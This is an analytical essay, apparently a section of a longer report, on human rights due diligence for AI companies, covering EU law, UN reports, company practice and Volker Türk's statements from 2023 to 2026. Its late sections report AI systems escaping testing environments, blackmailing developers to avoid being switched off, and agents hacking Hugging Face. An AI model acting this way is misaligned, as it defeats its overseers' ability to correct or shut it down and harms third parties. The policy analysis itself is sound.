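Most of these rules concern how a company should behave rather than what a model may do. They should remain useful as the technology changes, because a duty to look for severe harm applies to any model. But companies may produce the paperwork and change little, so the rules' effect depends heavily on enforcement.

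The European Union has found it difficult to turn due diligence into law. Its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to carry out due diligence. But under changes that EU legislators agreed in December 2025, it will apply only from July 2029, and only to EU companies with both more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, or foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. The directive also covers suppliers much better than customers' use of a product, so it would do more for the workers who label a developer's data than for the patient in the example.

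The UN Working Group's 2025 report covers States and businesses that buy or use AI without developing it. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, focused on systems built for specific tasks, so its findings apply only partly to generative AI. They are most relevant to deployers such as the clinic. The panel found that long and complex value chains make it unclear who is responsible. For example, when Spain's national football league was fined because biometric systems in stadiums had no data protection assessment, it replied that it was not responsible for processing the data.

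The Working Group was also dissatisfied with the new AI laws. The EU's AI Act allows companies to export systems that it bans within the EU. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each signatory decide how far to apply it to other companies. The Working Group recommended banning some uses of AI, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring.

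It also recommended shifting the burden of proof for AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities. This would matter a great deal to the patient, who cannot find out that the start-up switched off a filter. Roehrl goes further on access to information, proposing a treaty modelled on the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to environmental information, a say in decisions and access to justice.

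The UN Human Rights Office dealt with AI developers in a separate report that year. According to *United Nations*, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of the report, the Office recommended that States require companies to carry out human rights due diligence throughout the AI lifecycle. The Office also drew attention to the often exploitative conditions of workers who prepare data for AI.

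The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists the recommendations of the Office's report of 18 June 2026 on States' own obligations. States should assess AI systems continuously, through consultation, and look for harms that build up gradually or fall on whole groups. This partly answers the objection that an approach based on individual rights overlooks damage to society. If a State cannot effectively reduce the risks of using AI in areas such as policing, border control, welfare or the military, it should refrain from that use or prohibit it.

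The Office also wants States to regulate private companies along the whole chain. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* mentions data brokers and infrastructure providers as well as developers and deployers, which includes some of the suppliers that BSR left out. For higher-risk uses, the Office recommends regulators with the power to investigate, enforce the rules and order independent audits. Without these powers, a regulator investigating the patient's case might have to rely on the start-up's own account of what its filter was doing that night. The Office also wants States to stop companies from using excessive claims of trade secrecy to block access to justice.

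## What companies have done and what Volker Türk asks of them

B-Tech has no power to compel companies, so the effect of its case depends on whether they adopt the Guiding Principles voluntarily or governments require them to. Large technology companies have been in contact with the project for years, but much of that contact commits them to very little.

### How companies have taken part

The companies most closely involved are members of the Community of Practice, B-Tech's confidential forum. Google participates. At the Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025, Nathalie Stadelmann of the UN Human Rights Office mentioned Google's Alexandria Walden as someone she knew from the group, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Joining does not oblige a company to accept B-Tech's conclusions.

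Companies were less directly involved in the 2023 papers. BSR and the Global Network Initiative, which supported the work, both have technology companies as members, and Google was a founding member of the Initiative. These ties may have given companies a way to share their views, but they do not show that any company wrote the papers or agrees with them.

We learn even less from attendance at an event. According to the Global Network Initiative, people from industry, officials, academics, campaigners and investors discussed both the barriers to using the Guiding Principles and the opportunities at the Geneva summit of 30 November 2023. An executive could have attended to argue that the principles were impractical.

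In February 2024 Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, took his case to Silicon Valley and met OpenAI, Meta and Google, as Axios reported in *“Extremely concerned”: UN official warns Silicon Valley execs of AI dangers*. He also spoke at events, including at Stanford and Berkeley, attended by people from Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, Snap and Anthropic. Axios reported no promises from any of these companies. On whether the companies were taking the dangers seriously, Türk said that elections were on their minds but that he lacked the data to know whether it was enough.

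### What companies say they do

B-Tech gave two examples of human rights assessments in a September 2023 statement, two months before it published its overview of company practice. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the statement. Google's Celebrity Recognition API, a tool for identifying famous people, had undergone a human rights assessment. Microsoft had recently commissioned an assessment, based on the Guiding Principles, of its cloud and AI technologies for businesses. B-Tech took this work as a sign that human rights were a "promising foundation" for generative AI.

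Both are examples of due diligence, but they are weak evidence about generative AI. An assessor can work out fairly well who might be harmed by a tool that only recognises celebrities, whereas nobody can do that for a foundation model with thousands of uses. Microsoft's assessment covered a much wider range of technology, but Microsoft commissioned it voluntarily, and a less willing company could decide not to.

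Walden described Google's practice in more detail at the 2025 session. A corporate policy commits Google to the Guiding Principles, its board reviews human rights risks, and a human rights programme applies the commitment across its products. Google's AI principles build on that policy. Staff write more specific guidelines on matters such as privacy and discrimination, and technical teams look for problems through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Walden said none of this meant Google was "doing it perfectly".

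Walden's account fits the Guiding Principles quite well on the parts it covers, which are the policy commitment and the first two steps of due diligence. But she said little about how Google tracks its results or reports them to the public, and she gave no example of a product that Google had changed or held back. Her account shows that Google has procedures, but an outsider cannot tell from it how often they stop anything.

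Elina Thorström spoke for DNA, part of the telecoms group Telenor. DNA mostly uses AI rather than developing large models, and she leads a working group there that reviews its AI applications for risks to human rights, security and privacy, and for problems with data governance. She said Telenor's principles apply in every country where it operates, including Asian countries without an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should do this where the law is weak, though the evidence here is again the company's own description.

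Companies also lack a common method for assessing human rights impacts. Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of Women@TheTable pointed out at the same session that no international body had standardised these assessments, so two companies can both report that they have assessed a chatbot when they have done quite different things. B-Tech has published guidance on assessing generative AI. In July 2026 it was also working on a guide to due diligence for individual products, according to *Human Rights at the drawing board*, an account of a Geneva panel that month by the policy institute Research ICT Africa.

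The panellists worried about products that reach Africa, Asia or Latin America after the developer has finished its due diligence elsewhere. Pria Chetty, who runs the institute, argued that a product can comply with every rule in the country where it was designed and still fail people in the countries that receive it. She proposed writing human rights obligations into the technical specifications that product teams already produce, so that the obligations accompany the product. This seems a sensible way to pass a board's commitment on to engineers, who are more likely to work from a specification than from a corporate policy.

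A practical guide would probably help small companies most. A Global Network Initiative report on another Geneva event says that start-ups have the same responsibility as large companies but often lack the staff and money to meet it, and depend on Big Tech for models, data and computing power. Participants encouraged the large companies to share their testing resources and expertise.

### Questions that companies did not answer

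Companies have been less forthcoming about their investments in other AI developers. By April 2024, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google $2 billion. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which monitors companies' human rights records, asked all three how they carried out due diligence on such deals. It also contacted the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. It gave them three weeks to respond and offered extra time.

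None of them replied, the Centre reported in *Big Tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach* (2024). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had policies on human rights and on responsible AI, but the Centre found that none of the responsible AI policies clearly explained how due diligence applied to investments.

The companies may have done due diligence but kept silent on their lawyers' advice, especially as the UK's competition authority had just announced that it would scrutinise Big Tech's role in AI start-ups. But Ruggie wanted companies to "know and show" that they respect human rights, and a company that will not answer questions does not show this. It was fair to ask, because an investor who puts billions of dollars into a developer probably has far more leverage over it than an ordinary customer does.

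Yuval Shany, a professor who studied the subject as a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, makes a broader criticism in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). He writes that people have increasingly expected international human rights bodies to find effective ways to apply their standards to technology companies and hold them accountable, but that these expectations "remain largely unmet". He acknowledges B-Tech's work but finds that nobody has yet produced a detailed and widely supported plan for applying human rights law to AI.

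Türk also criticizes companies. Some major ones have only very general human rights policies, which do not explain which norms apply to their AI products or how, and they tend not to offer an independent complaints mechanism. B-Tech's taxonomy partly addresses the vagueness of these policies by connecting ten rights to particular harms of generative AI, and a company could build a more specific policy on it. The taxonomy does not address the lack of complaints mechanisms. People harmed by a chatbot need somewhere to complain, and under the Guiding Principles companies have been expected since 2011 to set up or join complaint procedures.

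Shany calls the existing framework for business "arguably, under-effective", but he recommends developing his proposed AI bill of human rights through soft law (standards that are not legally binding) rather than a treaty, at least for now.

### Türk's statements from 2023 to 2026

Türk opened the Geneva summit in November 2023 by criticising policymakers. He said the many policy initiatives on AI were mostly inconsistent and often gave human rights too little emphasis.

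In California three months later, he told companies through Axios, "You have already existing obligations and you need to apply them." He was referring to the Guiding Principles, but his language was stronger than theirs, since they are not binding. *Human rights must anchor the digital age, says UN’s Türk* (2025), carried by Global Issues, reports that he spoke of States' "legal obligations" and companies' "duties" at a UN meeting on the information society in July 2025.

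By November 2025 Türk was talking more about law. At the UN's Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva, he called it "worrying" that some governments were rolling back laws that require companies to respect human rights, and urged them to reverse course. UN News' *UN rights chief: AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025) reports that he also reaffirmed his support for a binding treaty on business and human rights, which States have been negotiating for years. He pointed to courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that had found companies could be held accountable for abuses linked to their business. The next month, EU legislators agreed to narrow the EU's due diligence directive.

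In February 2026 Türk attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He told Sharma (2026), in *UN rights chief: AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*, that companies should have to assess the human rights impact of AI tools when they design, roll out and market them, and compared this with the long testing of new medicines. The comparison implies more than he asked for, because a regulator decides whether a drug company's tests are good enough.

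His tone became much more urgent in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, when he called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI "before it is too late". At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry, according to *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update* (2026), which the UN Office at Geneva (UNOG) published with his Office. He promised to write to AI companies about steps they could take immediately.

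Türk was now worried about losing control of AI. He said that a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off (Raja, 2026, *UN: Advanced AI could pose an “existential” threat*). He did not explain how such a system might threaten humanity. A spokeswoman for his Office said that failures could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and mentioned that OpenAI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July (The Nightly, 2026, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*).

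The open letter followed on 14 September. Türk wrote that voluntary self-regulation by frontier AI companies, those developing the most advanced models, was "nowhere near sufficient". He asked the countries that host them to do three things, as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports:

- require companies to report serious incidents;
- verify what AI systems are capable of;
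- make human rights due diligence mandatory.

Türk wanted the United States and China in particular to align their approaches so that companies would not benefit from a race to the bottom.

Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay arguing that companies should pace AI development so that safeguards could keep up. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but did not want governments to wait for it. He sent his letter to both countries and AI developers, and complained that the world was relying almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

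He returned to this concentration of power on 19 November, at the RightsX summit in Geneva. He said that five companies owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that a select few were governing the technology in an "almost mediaeval way". *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that he thought sharing AI's benefits fairly would take goodwill from companies as well as regulation and accountability. He said that even a bottle of milk has to pass layers of tests and rules before it reaches a shop.

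### Has Türk given up on voluntary responsibility?

In 2024 Volker Türk told companies to apply the standards they already had, and in 2026 he told governments to force them to do so. In between, companies released increasingly powerful models, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced that some of their models had broken out of testing environments.

But Türk kept asking companies to act on their own. He wrote to them in September, welcomed Amodei's proposal and was still calling for goodwill in November. He had also supported binding rules before the September letter. He backed a treaty in 2025, and at the forum session that June, Stadelmann presented a recommendation from Türk's Office that States require companies to carry out due diligence and encourage them to publish the results. B-Tech's September 2023 statement had already called for both mandatory and voluntary measures, in line with Ruggie's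 "smart mix".

The word "voluntary" causes some of the confusion. Under self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and can relax them when a competitor gets ahead, which it cannot do with the Guiding Principles. Türk can therefore reject self-regulation as inadequate and still hold companies to their responsibility under the principles. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, similarly argues in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the companies behind the most consequential systems have responsibilities they cannot meet through voluntary self-regulation alone.

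Calls for law were part of the approach from the beginning, and Türk has not abandoned it. But some of his requests go further than the Guiding Principles. An agreed red line would come close to listing products that companies must never build, which Ruggie did not do. Türk also wants governments to check what the models themselves can do, while Ruggie, in his commentary, treats independent verification as a way to make a company's human rights reporting more credible.

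Türk's new demands make sense given the harm he now has in mind. If an AI system escaped human control and caused a global catastrophe, the harm would be as severe as possible on all three of the Guiding Principles' measures. Remedy would be useless, since there might be nobody left to pay or receive compensation. People would have to rely on prevention, and it is hard to see why they should leave that to companies that are racing each other.

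### Would penalties make companies less candid?

Jhalak Kakkar, who works on technology policy in India, offered an argument for softer rules at the 2025 session. Kakkar suggested that the lack of enforcement critics complain about might be what makes human rights due diligence valuable, because companies may be more willing to do it when they know they won't be penalized. Presumably the reasoning is that a company looks harder for problems, and writes about them more honestly, if a regulator or court can't use its findings against it.

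This point has some merit, because a developer that faces a large fine for every risk it documents has a reason to document fewer.

Byungil Oh of the South Korean digital rights group Jinbonet told the panel about a tool for assessing AI's impact on human rights, which South Korea's National Human Rights Commission released in 2024. Oh helped develop it, and found it very useful when his group tried it on one of the Commission's own pilot systems. But few others had used it, which he thought was mainly because no law required them to. Some companies may assess risks internally, he said, but independent assessments that involve the people affected are rare. Türk welcomed South Korea's progress on AI governance in his September 2026 speech, but the country's new AI law only calls for efforts to carry out such assessments. Civil society groups wanted to make them compulsory for high-risk systems.

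Korean companies faced no penalty for using the tool and still mostly ignored it. This is only one country's experience with one tool, so it does not settle the matter, but it is directly relevant to Kakkar's claim. Questions about AI investments similarly went unanswered when no law required Amazon, Google or Microsoft to reply. Candour is also of limited use to the public if it stays inside the company, and Kakkar herself said that without some disclosure it is hard to identify emerging problems.

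Some companies accept at least a limited legal duty. Walden told Oh that many companies, including Google, had supported the EU's approach of requiring impact assessments for high-risk uses. This support commits companies that develop foundation models to less than it may seem, because a duty tied to particular uses falls largely on whoever uses the model in those ways.

A law could keep some of the benefit Kakkar describes by punishing companies that fail to look for problems or hide what they find, and reducing penalties for those that promptly report and fix a problem. Legislators would still have to decide how serious a risk must be before a company has to act on it, a threshold Kakkar said was proving difficult to specify.
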